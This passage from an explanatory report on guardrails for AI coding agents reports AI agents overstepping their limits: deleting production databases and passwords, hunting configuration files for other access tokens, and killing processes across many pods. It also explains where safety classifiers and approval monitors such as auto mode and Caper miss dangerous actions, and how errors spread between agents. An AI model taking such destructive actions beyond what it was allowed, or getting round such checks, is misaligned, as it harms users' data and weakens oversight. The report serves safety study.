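The neutral note serves as a control for the warnings. It is as long as the full warning but does not mention the hazard, and it had almost no effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. Stating the consequence made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note gave only the fact, and in 1 of 40 when it also gave the consequence. In the Replit replication, the full warning is that the tests drop the production database.

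Repeating the rule helped much less, which fits Lemkin's experience with his eleven warnings. An agent can be told not to make changes and still not know that running a test changes live data.

In a second experiment, the researchers cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, with one edit at a time to what it had read. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 94 of these, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. But in 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49, the model kept choosing the harmful step even with a warning immediately before it, so only an enforced block would have been reliable for these models.

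Someone also has to know about the hazard to write the warning. The researchers knew about it because they had built it in. A company that knows its tests erase live records can disconnect the tests from those records, and then it doesn't need a warning. Warnings are more useful where the dangerous connection has to stay, such as in a tool for deleting servers.

### Shipped products and accidents that did not repeat

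All of these trials ran in simulated settings, mostly with a simple program that passed the model's actions to its tools. Wang and colleagues therefore replayed ten accidents involving destructive actions in two real coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with approval prompts switched off. Nine of the ten accidents did not happen in any session with either product. In the Replit replication, both agents stopped and asked for permission.

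The tenth accident happened every time. Apple's iCloud can keep a file online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. The agents copied such placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals, so the contents were lost. Neither model detected the problem, because the copies matched the placeholders and passed the user's check.

The same two models caused harm about as often in the researchers' own program (3 and 4 of 30 sessions) as in the products (3 and 3), so it would be a mistake to credit the products' design for the nine accidents that did not happen. The models avoid most of these particular accidents without help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither product runs, caused harm in four of the ten accidents.

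Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their replications. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because it counts a replication as successful if any model, including older ones, caused harm at least once, even after the researchers had revised the replication. In twelve replications, no model ever caused the harm. Seven of these involve destructive actions or cloud operations, and one is a version of the deletion that press reports blame for the 13-hour Amazon outage. The published accounts of these accidents give the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the researchers had to guess at the context. The method is therefore least informative about one of the most disruptive accidents attributed to an agent.

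The trials also don't measure severity. The checking program records only whether the specified harm occurred, so deleting a demonstration app's records would count the same as deleting a hospital's. Each session has a limit of between 10 and 26 steps and runs offline on invented data. It ends before any cascade would begin, such as a customer finding a booking missing or another company's software acting on the incomplete records.

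The study is good evidence that guardrails can prevent known mistakes, and it gives a first estimate of how many they miss. To test whether guardrails cover cascading failures, a trial would have to connect the damaged database to systems that depend on it and keep them running after the deletion.

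## Automatic approval of coding agents' commands

The traditional guardrail for coding agents is a prompt for the user to approve each command. The accidents at PocketOS and Replit don't show how much protection these prompts give. Anthropic measured this for its own coding agent, Claude Code, and has since replaced most of the prompts with an automatic check called auto mode.

### Why human approval wears off

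Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't accept everything. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people who answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day stop reading them.

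Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

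Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers may have been less careful than developers at work because they had no code or data of their own to lose. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they stayed the same throughout. The simulated user who confirmed actions in the trials by Wang and colleagues did not tire in this way.

### How auto mode decides

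As Anthropic describes it, auto mode sorts each action in three steps:

1. Allow rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user has chosen to allow always. Auto mode sets aside user rules that are so broad they would let through almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
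3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, an AI model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material and can overrule the first. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, a person has to take over.

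The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's own text nor the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the agent's text because a plausible but wrong justification from the agent could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed tool outputs mainly to keep out instructions planted by attackers. Including both also made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions, in which an agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. Without them, however, the classifier lacks information the agent has gathered. If the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

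Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. The PocketOS deletion seems to have involved both. One case in Anthropic's internal incident log began similarly, with an agent hitting a login error and searching configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode is designed to block such a search, but it wasn't in use at PocketOS, which used Cursor.

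### Misses and false blocks

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use and misses on 52 real overeager actions.

| Check | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because an employee refused each of the 52 or someone flagged it afterwards.

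The second stage makes auto mode far less annoying but more than doubles the misses. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can never catch anything the first let through. An added check reduces misses only if it can block an action by itself.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Vague requests are therefore a natural place to look for failures. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ji and colleagues built a stress test of auto mode from requests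 with unclear targets and scope.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It used a model to grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Deleting rows from a production database counts as 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company as 10. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks. The percentages also don't cover sessions that were never flagged.

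Auto mode can stop large mistakes as well as small ones. In one case inside Anthropic, where the danger was visible in the commands, it blocked an agent that tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

### Running a command before approving it

A command's text often doesn't show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever is listed under "clean" in a project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. Depending on the project, this may delete temporary files or the source code and its history. The test run in the Replit replication had the same problem, since its command contained no reference to live records.

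Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that judges a command by its effects:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records changes to files, attempts to connect to other computers, and output.
3. A second AI model, the approver, receives a short report of these effects along with the user's task, the conversation so far and the command.
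4. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

They tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a development request causes harm. The second benchmark has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. Each dangerous task has a matched control with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

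| System | Harm on SABER | Harm hidden in a tool | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Five other existing systems | 15.0% to 21.2% | 35.3% to 94.1% | 0% to 15.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The range for safe twins leaves out one of the five systems, which never blocks a command.

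The fairest comparison with auto mode is Caper inside Claude Code, where the agent and the approving model were the same. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, so the results do not measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Wu and colleagues corrected errors they found in SABER's scoring. With the original scoring, harm was 9.0% with Caper and 16.0% with auto mode. Only 174 of the SABER tasks test for agents' mistakes on reasonable requests. In the others, the user asks for something dangerous or the files contain planted instructions.

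Caper did no better than auto mode at preventing the kind of accident that hit PocketOS and Replit. In SABER's 82-task data-destruction category, the harm rate was 14.3% with Caper, 18.2% with Caper inside Claude Code and 13.0% with auto mode. Caper's advantage came mostly from other categories, such as leaked information and tampered code. A likely reason is that a report can show that records are gone, but the approver must still judge whether the user wanted them gone.

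However, agents safely completed fewer of the SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval (57.4%), because with Caper they more often declined a task or stopped to ask the user.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo effects outside the container, such as a sent message or a deletion on another company's servers. Caper therefore switches the network off during the trial run, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could answer network requests with placeholders. If PocketOS's agent had used such a system, the report would have shown a request to Railway, but it could not have shown what was on the disk, because the deletion would have happened at Railway. A delay enforced by the host still protects data in that case.

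### When two safeguards miss the same case

Builders often add a second safeguard to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail on different cases:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both miss 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%. If they share a weakness, the second check misses more than 17% of the dangerous actions that the first one missed, so more than 3% get past both. When several safeguards fail at once because of a shared weakness, it is called a common-cause failure.

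Suppose that 10% of dangerous actions look harmless in the text, so every check that reads only the text misses them. Each check also misses about 8% of the remaining dangerous actions, independently of the other checks, so it misses about 17% of dangerous actions overall. The percentages in the table follow from these invented numbers.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared weakness |
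|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10.0% |

With the shared weakness, a third check is almost useless, and someone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk twentyfold.

The safe twins show this weakness. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the identical command in 3.9% of the safe twins. TS-Guard, a model trained to detect risky actions, blocked 8.8% of each. More caution does not solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's approver the full conversation without a report of effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and harm fell to 7.8%.

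People and classifiers may share weaknesses too. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have rejected about 16. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have cut the miss rate only from auto mode's 11.0% to 10.4%.

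Written rules are another common second layer. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public Claude Code instruction files and found that the product's built-in controls could enforce only about 4% to 16% of their security rules. Without custom code, the remaining rules are only advisory, so the misreading that leads an agent into a mistake can also lead it to break the rule against that mistake. Permission limits can also overlap. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) found no measurable benefit from adding a third layer of limits to two others in a test on synthetic company tasks.

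A second safeguard is more likely to help if it uses different information from the first, as Caper's report of effects does, or acts in a different place, as a host's delayed deletion does.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

The number of accidents also depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using 500 harmless requests with approval checks switched off. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

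Each scenario contains traps, which are actions the user did not authorise, and a program checks afterwards whether the agent took any of them. The researchers kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent took fewer of these actions than a scripted reckless one. Human reviewers agreed with 19 of the 25 violations the program had reported in a sample of 50 runs, so the measured rates are probably somewhat too high.

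Telling the agent what it may do seemed to help a great deal in a small test but much less in a larger one. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request stated what the user consented to, but did so in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that passage. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording and the files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Stating the limits takes little effort and may help in some situations, but these results do not support relying on it.

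The choice of product made a larger difference, although the safer product was different in each of the two studies. In the first benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark by largely the same team, in which the same model overstepped in 19.6% of runs in Claude Code and 42.8% in OpenHands.

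In the second benchmark, testers put pressure on the agents, focused on the scenarios that most often caused trouble, and counted any unrequested addition or removal of a file as a violation. The overall rate of 19.5% across 10,000 runs therefore shows how often testers can provoke agents to overstep, and everyday rates are probably lower. The reversal also means a company should not choose a product based on one such benchmark.

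### Whether people delegate more

Many users had stopped relying on prompts before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve shell commands automatically. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode adds a check for these users, who had little or none before, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully.

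People also seem to give agents more work when approval becomes easier. Among the companies that have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic. The most productive developers may have been the first to switch, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story, describes a developer whose work across several code repositories no longer stalls on requests for access, and whose routine jobs now run unattended. One of these jobs, compiling daily notes, carries little risk, but working across several repositories without interruption gives a mistake more places to do damage.

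The formula from the first section gives the growth in exposure to dangerous commands that would cancel auto mode's benefit. In the experiment with paid testers, people missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%, so exposure would have to grow nearly eightfold. The rates of serious harm in flagged sessions differ by a factor of only 2.6, so by that measure 2.6-fold growth would be enough. The 25% increase in pull requests is well below either threshold, but pull requests measure how much work agents do, not how much authority they have. None of these figures shows whether users now let agents touch production systems that they used to keep off limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

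Auto mode also concentrates risk in one classifier. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code's interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Tired people miss more dangerous commands, but they don't all miss the same ones. If a software update made an ordinary command destructive without changing its text, the classifier could approve that command for many users on the same day.

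## Errors passed from one agent to another

The guardrails at PocketOS, at Replit and in Claude Code all deal with harmful actions by a single agent. When several agents work as a team, each relies on what the others have written, so an error can spread without any agent doing something a guardrail would flag as dangerous. If agents had staffed the rental counters after the PocketOS deletion, they might have trusted the incomplete records and rented out cars that were already booked.

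### How a wrong output becomes a trusted input

Suppose one agent plans a data analysis, a second writes the code and a third reviews it. The planner wrongly states that the sales figures have moved to a new address. The programmer receives this statement as part of its task, with nothing to show whether anyone has checked it, and writes code that uses the address. The reviewer compares the code with the plan, finds that they match and approves the code. The error is now supported by the plan, the code and the review, so a fourth agent that reads all three seems to have more reason to believe it than the programmer had.

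An outside check could stop this sequence. Running the code will reveal the error at once if the new address doesn't exist, but if the address holds an old copy of the figures, the code will run normally and produce wrong results. Reid and colleagues note that errors surface quickly in software because programs can check the output, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may find the same wrong claim plausible, which would be a common-cause failure. Using different models should reduce the overlap, but there is little evidence that this improves results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 teams that mixed different models on a web research task. Mixed teams with a central coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model.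 Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in them. These scores measure success at the task, so they don't show whether the mixed teams shared fewer errors.

How agents are connected determines how many of them read an error. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hub, a coordinator's message reaches every worker, but a worker's message reaches only the coordinator. In a mesh, every agent reads every message.

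### How far a planted error spread

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in teams of three or four agents and counted how many agents adopted it, meaning that their output repeated the error or relied on it. Agents that mentioned the error only to reject it did not count.

The teams used six common software frameworks for connecting agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph use a hub, and AutoGen and CAMEL let all agents read a shared conversation. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in LangChain. Giving one agent the role of reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

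In the two hub frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error planted with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one planted with a worker reached only 15.9% of them in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

These rates probably overstate how far an agent's own mistake would spread, because the researchers tested the six frameworks by writing the error into the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. The set-up is more like an outdated configuration file than a mistake by another agent.

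A separate experiment came closer to such a mistake. The researchers inserted a plain false message into the team's work and checked whether the final product contained the error. They ran each framework 60 times on each of three kinds of task: data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. In most combinations, between 0% and 12% of the final products contained the error. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, with 47%. (Messages that the researchers disguised to look trustworthy did far more damage, but deliberate disguise is a feature of attacks rather than accidents.)

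Correcting an error later leaves more faulty work to clean up. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, an average of one round of work already contained the error, compared with 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. They call this "consensus inertia", but the count measures how much faulty work had accumulated, not whether the agents resisted the correction.

These teams were all small, but an incident in July 2026 involving many OpenAI agents showed that agents can also influence one another in large numbers.

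### Blocking errors between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that reads each message before it reaches the next agent:

1. An AI model splits the message into single claims.
2. The safeguard compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through those that follow from the record.
3. If a claim contradicts the record, the safeguard holds the message and sends the claim back with the conflicting evidence. It removes the claim if the sender keeps repeating it.
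4. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the response depends on the setting. The fast setting passes the claim on with a label marking it as uncertain. The balanced setting checks such claims only if they come from influential agents, such as coordinators. The strict setting checks all of them against a knowledge base, with the help of an AI model.

The researchers tested the safeguard with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The final product was free of the planted error in 89% of runs with the fast setting, 93% with the balanced one and 94% with the strict one. The paper's summary describes this as at least 89% of runs, but 89% is an average, and the worst combination of framework, setting and message reached only 58%.

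Two thirds of those runs used disguised messages. Plain false messages are more relevant to accidents, and the safeguard's benefit against them depended on the framework. In MetaGPT, the safeguard reduced the share of products containing the error from about 21% to between 0% and 4%. In LangGraph, plain messages corrupted at most 12% of products on any kind of task without the safeguard, and 4% to 8% with it. Asking MetaGPT's agents to review their own messages left 17.5% of products with the error, and the difference from 21% could be due to chance.

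The safeguard worked only because it could block messages. When the researchers ran the strict setting without letting it hold back or return claims, it still detected errors, but only 3.1% of products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no safeguard, even though the detection used nearly five times as much text processing. Without blocking, the safeguard was only advisory, like the written rules at PocketOS.

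The strict setting, which checked everything, used about 58,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for each usable product without the error. The balanced setting used about 31,000 and protected almost as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking the agents with the most readers.

Such a safeguard has to see every message to work across a whole team. A company that runs all the agents can arrange this. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from two others, one in which companies connect their agents under agreed rules and one in which agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In both of these, failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply.

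### Chains that reduce errors

Passing work along can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three agents answered a question in turn, each seeing the original question and all earlier answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

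The improvement may have come from differences between the models rather than from the chain. The average score for each position exactly matches the average for one model, so GPT-5.3 apparently always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. If so, the hallucination score may have improved because LLaMA-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims. Factual accuracy, however, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

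Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. Later agents corrected or weakened the claim in 54.6% of cases and made it worse in 7.3%. In another 15.2%, they deleted the claim or spoiled a correct one.

These results probably differ from those of Xie and colleagues because of what the agents could check. The questions covered topics such as photosynthesis and DNA, where a model can compare an earlier answer with what it already knows. General knowledge doesn't help an agent decide whether a company's data source has moved. Errors about a company's own systems may therefore spread more easily than errors about the wider world, and an agent working on those systems depends on such local facts.

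### What the 17-fold figure measures

In a much-quoted result, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and that central coordination reduces this to 4.4-fold. These figures estimate, from the text that the agents produce, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that a team fails 17.2 times as often as one agent.

A simple calculation shows why 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. If n agents work on separate parts of a task, each fails with probability p, and one failure spoils the whole, then

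P(team fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n·p

The team can therefore fail at most n times as often as a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this limit and cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures alongside it. Those figures come from teams of at most four agents, so the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's could not have exceeded 4.

Kim and colleagues also report each arrangement's success rate across six sets of test tasks and nine models. The failure rates below come from those figures.

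| Arrangement | Extra-work factor | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

Independent agents did worst, but their failure rate was only 18% higher than a single agent's. "Independent" meant that the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so nothing could catch an error. The researchers also gave every arrangement the same total reasoning budget, so each agent in a team had less to use. In their statistical analysis, the extra-work factor on its own did not significantly predict success.

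Adding a coordinator reduced some errors but introduced others. In 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, agents overlooked information they had already been given, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. Misunderstandings between agents, which a single agent cannot have, occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 12.4% when the workers could also contact each other directly. In the formula from the first section, these misunderstandings would count as added hazard.

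### Fewer first errors or less spread

These experiments are all too small to produce a very large cascade, but a branching model can show what such a cascade would depend on. Mathematicians use branching models for anything that multiplies by passing from one case to the next, such as an infection.

Suppose each error causes m further errors on average. One initial error causes m errors, which together cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total number of errors, including the first, is on average

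1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

At m = 0.9, each initial error leads to 10 errors in all, so 100 initial errors a year produce 1,000. A preventive guardrail could halve that total by cutting the initial errors to 50, and containment could do the same by lowering m to 0.8, so that each initial error leads to 5 errors in all.

The two have the same effect on the average but very different effects on large cascades. To calculate these, the model also needs to say how much the number of further errors varies. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent chance events. The probability that one initial error leads to exactly n errors in all is then

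P(N = n) = e^(−mn) · (mn)^(n−1) / n!

Adding this up for every n above 500 gives the chance that an initial error grows into a cascade of more than 500 errors. That chance is about 1 in 2,900 at m = 0.9 and about 1 in 60 million at m = 0.8.

| Situation | Initial errors a year | m | All errors a year | Time between cascades above 500 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 29 years |
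| Half the initial errors | 50 | 0.9 | 500 | 58 years |
| Less spread | 100 | 0.8 | 500 | About 600,000 years |

Halving the initial errors halves the frequency of these cascades, while lowering m to 0.8 cuts it about 20,000-fold. A large cascade has to last many rounds, and a lower m makes each round less likely to lead to another.

For small cascades, prevention does better. The next table shows the chance that one initial error leads to a cascade above a given size.

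| Size of cascade | m = 0.9 | m = 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 errors | 1 in 6 | 1 in 9 | 1.6-fold |
| More than 100 errors | 1 in 58 | 1 in 730 | 12-fold |
| More than 500 errors | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 60 million | About 20,000-fold |

Halving the initial errors halves the frequency in every row, so preventing mistakes reduces small and large cascades by the same proportion. Containment mainly reduces the frequency of the largest ones. A company that compares the two by counting everyday incidents would see mostly small cascades and could wrongly conclude that prevention also works better against disasters.

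Lowering m can also help against errors outside a preventive guardrail's coverage.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

The 20,000-fold figure assumes that errors spread fairly evenly. In a hub, a coordinator's error reaches every other agent, while a worker's error usually doesn't spread. When most errors cause no others and a few cause many, a single error can start a large cascade, and the average (m) matters less. If the spread is very uneven (a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion of 0.1, in place of the Poisson), lowering m from 0.9 to 0.8 makes cascades above 500 errors only about five times rarer. That is still better than the twofold gain from halving the initial errors. In such a system, it would make sense to concentrate checks on the few agents whose errors reach many others.

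The model also treats initial errors as independent. If hundreds of agents run on the same AI model and misread the same instruction, hundreds of errors appear at once without spreading from one agent to another, and a check on the messages between agents would come too late. Avoiding the misreading would prevent all of these errors.

The assumption that m is constant is also doubtful. In the model that Xie and colleagues fit to their experiments, an agent becomes more likely to adopt a claim as more of the agents it reads repeat it, so m can rise as an error spreads. Load can have a similar effect in computer systems, where an overload can sustain itself. A good safety record may also raise m if it leads builders to connect more agents, much as other systems adapt to their safeguards.

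If m rises above 1, the average total number of errors no longer has a limit. At m = 1.2, about 31% of initial errors would start a cascade that keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. Lowering m to 1.1 would reduce that share to about 18%, but runaway cascades would still be possible, so containment brings its large benefit only if it pushes m below 1.

It is unclear whether the message safeguard achieved this. According to the fitted model, an error initially grows if

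β·ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts an error from another agent in one round, ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the error. In LangGraph, the strict setting lowered β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents that had adopted the error by the end of the run fell from 80% to 4%. But the estimate of δ was zero, so the condition for growth still held. This suggests that the safeguard only slowed the spread, and that the error could still reach every agent in a longer run. Short runs give only a rough estimate of δ, so longer tests are needed to show whether the safeguard would fail.

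The simple branching model has no separate δ because it counts every error, including those that are later corrected. Correcting an error lowers m only if it happens before another agent uses the error. After that, each copy must be corrected separately. The claims that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked suggest that agents often correct each other on familiar subjects, but in the trials that Xie and colleagues ran without a safeguard, the estimates of δ were at most 0.10.

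Finally, the number of agents in a real system limits how far an error can spread among them. In a team of four, 100% adoption of an error means only four agents are in error. A cascade of hundreds of errors needs a larger network or a route from the agents into other software.

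## Cloud outages and the simple bugs behind them

Cloud services, which rent out computers and databases over the internet, have a much longer history of cascading failures than AI agents do. Their engineers have recorded large and small failures, so researchers can check whether both kinds have the same causes.

### How small errors took down whole systems

The best evidence that simple precautions prevent large failures comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They studied five widely used programs that store or process data on many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 of the serious failures reported since 2010 and traced each one through bug reports, logs and source code. They classified 48 of them as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users could not use the system normally.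 This threshold is much lower than 50 casualties or $1 billion, since the collapse of one company's system is enough to meet it.

All five programs are built to survive faults. When a disk fails or another computer doesn't respond, the software signals an error, and code called an error handler responds to it. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the original error was not fatal, but the handler responded incorrectly.

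| What was wrong with the error handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| It shut down the system over a minor error | 8% |
| It was unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| It was wrong in a way that any test running it would expose | 23% |
| It was wrong in a more complex way | 34% |
| Nothing, the cause lay elsewhere | 8% |

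The first four rows add up to the 58% of cases that simple tests or code reviews could have caught. In one of these cases, an unfinished handler in MapReduce left programs hanging across a cluster of 4,000 computers, and the user had to log in to each computer to stop them.

The complex cases are harder to foresee. In HDFS, one computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted these reports without checking and marked the blocks as permanently lost, so nobody could read them.

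Only 25% of the non-catastrophic failures involved a mishandled error. Combining the two percentages gives about 82 failures with a mishandled error, of which 44 (54%) were catastrophic. Only 4 (3%) of the other 116 or so were catastrophic. Most small failures therefore lacked the kind of bug involved in most catastrophic ones, and a company that fixed only the bugs behind its everyday failures could have missed those behind its worst. An older study of IBM's MVS operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite, found a similar but weaker pattern, with faulty error recovery causing 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact failures.

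An error handler is itself a safeguard. The faults that triggered these failures were varied and often ordinary, and Yuan and colleagues think it is impossible to eliminate them all in a large data centre. This supports simple precautions, but mainly those that stop a small fault from spreading.

### What a simple checker found

Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program called Aspirator, which searches code for the patterns in the first three rows of the table. It works on Java programs, and four of the five systems are written in Java. They calculate that it could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in those four systems if developers had used it and fixed the bugs it found.

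That figure is retrospective because the researchers tested Aspirator's rules on the same failures they had derived them from, which makes a good result likely. In a fairer test, they ran Aspirator on current versions of nine widely used systems, most of which other bug-finding tools had already checked. It found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Aspirator finds real faults, but nobody knows how many would have caused an outage.

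A warning also doesn't specify what the handler should do instead. In CloudStack, a program for running cloud services, one empty handler contains the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me."

The 92% may also overstate how many large outages come from such bugs. The sample came from bug-tracking databases, and each selected failure ended with a patch or a changed setting. If a system collapses under load with every part working as designed, there may be no bug to report.

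### Overloads that outlast their cause

Two of the repairs Yuan and colleagues describe made the program retry after an error. Retrying is sensible when one request fails, but it can bring down a service when thousands fail together.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, introduced the term metastable failure for an outage that continues after its trigger has gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, extended the idea and illustrated it with a retry storm:

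1. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700.
2. Some interference in the background cuts its capacity to 600.
3. Requests begin to time out, and the programs that sent them try again. If every request goes out twice, the load rises to 1,400.
4. The interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. Answers keep arriving too late, so the retries continue.

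The service could easily handle the original 700 requests, but it can't return to that load unless engineers turn away traffic, limit retries or add capacity.

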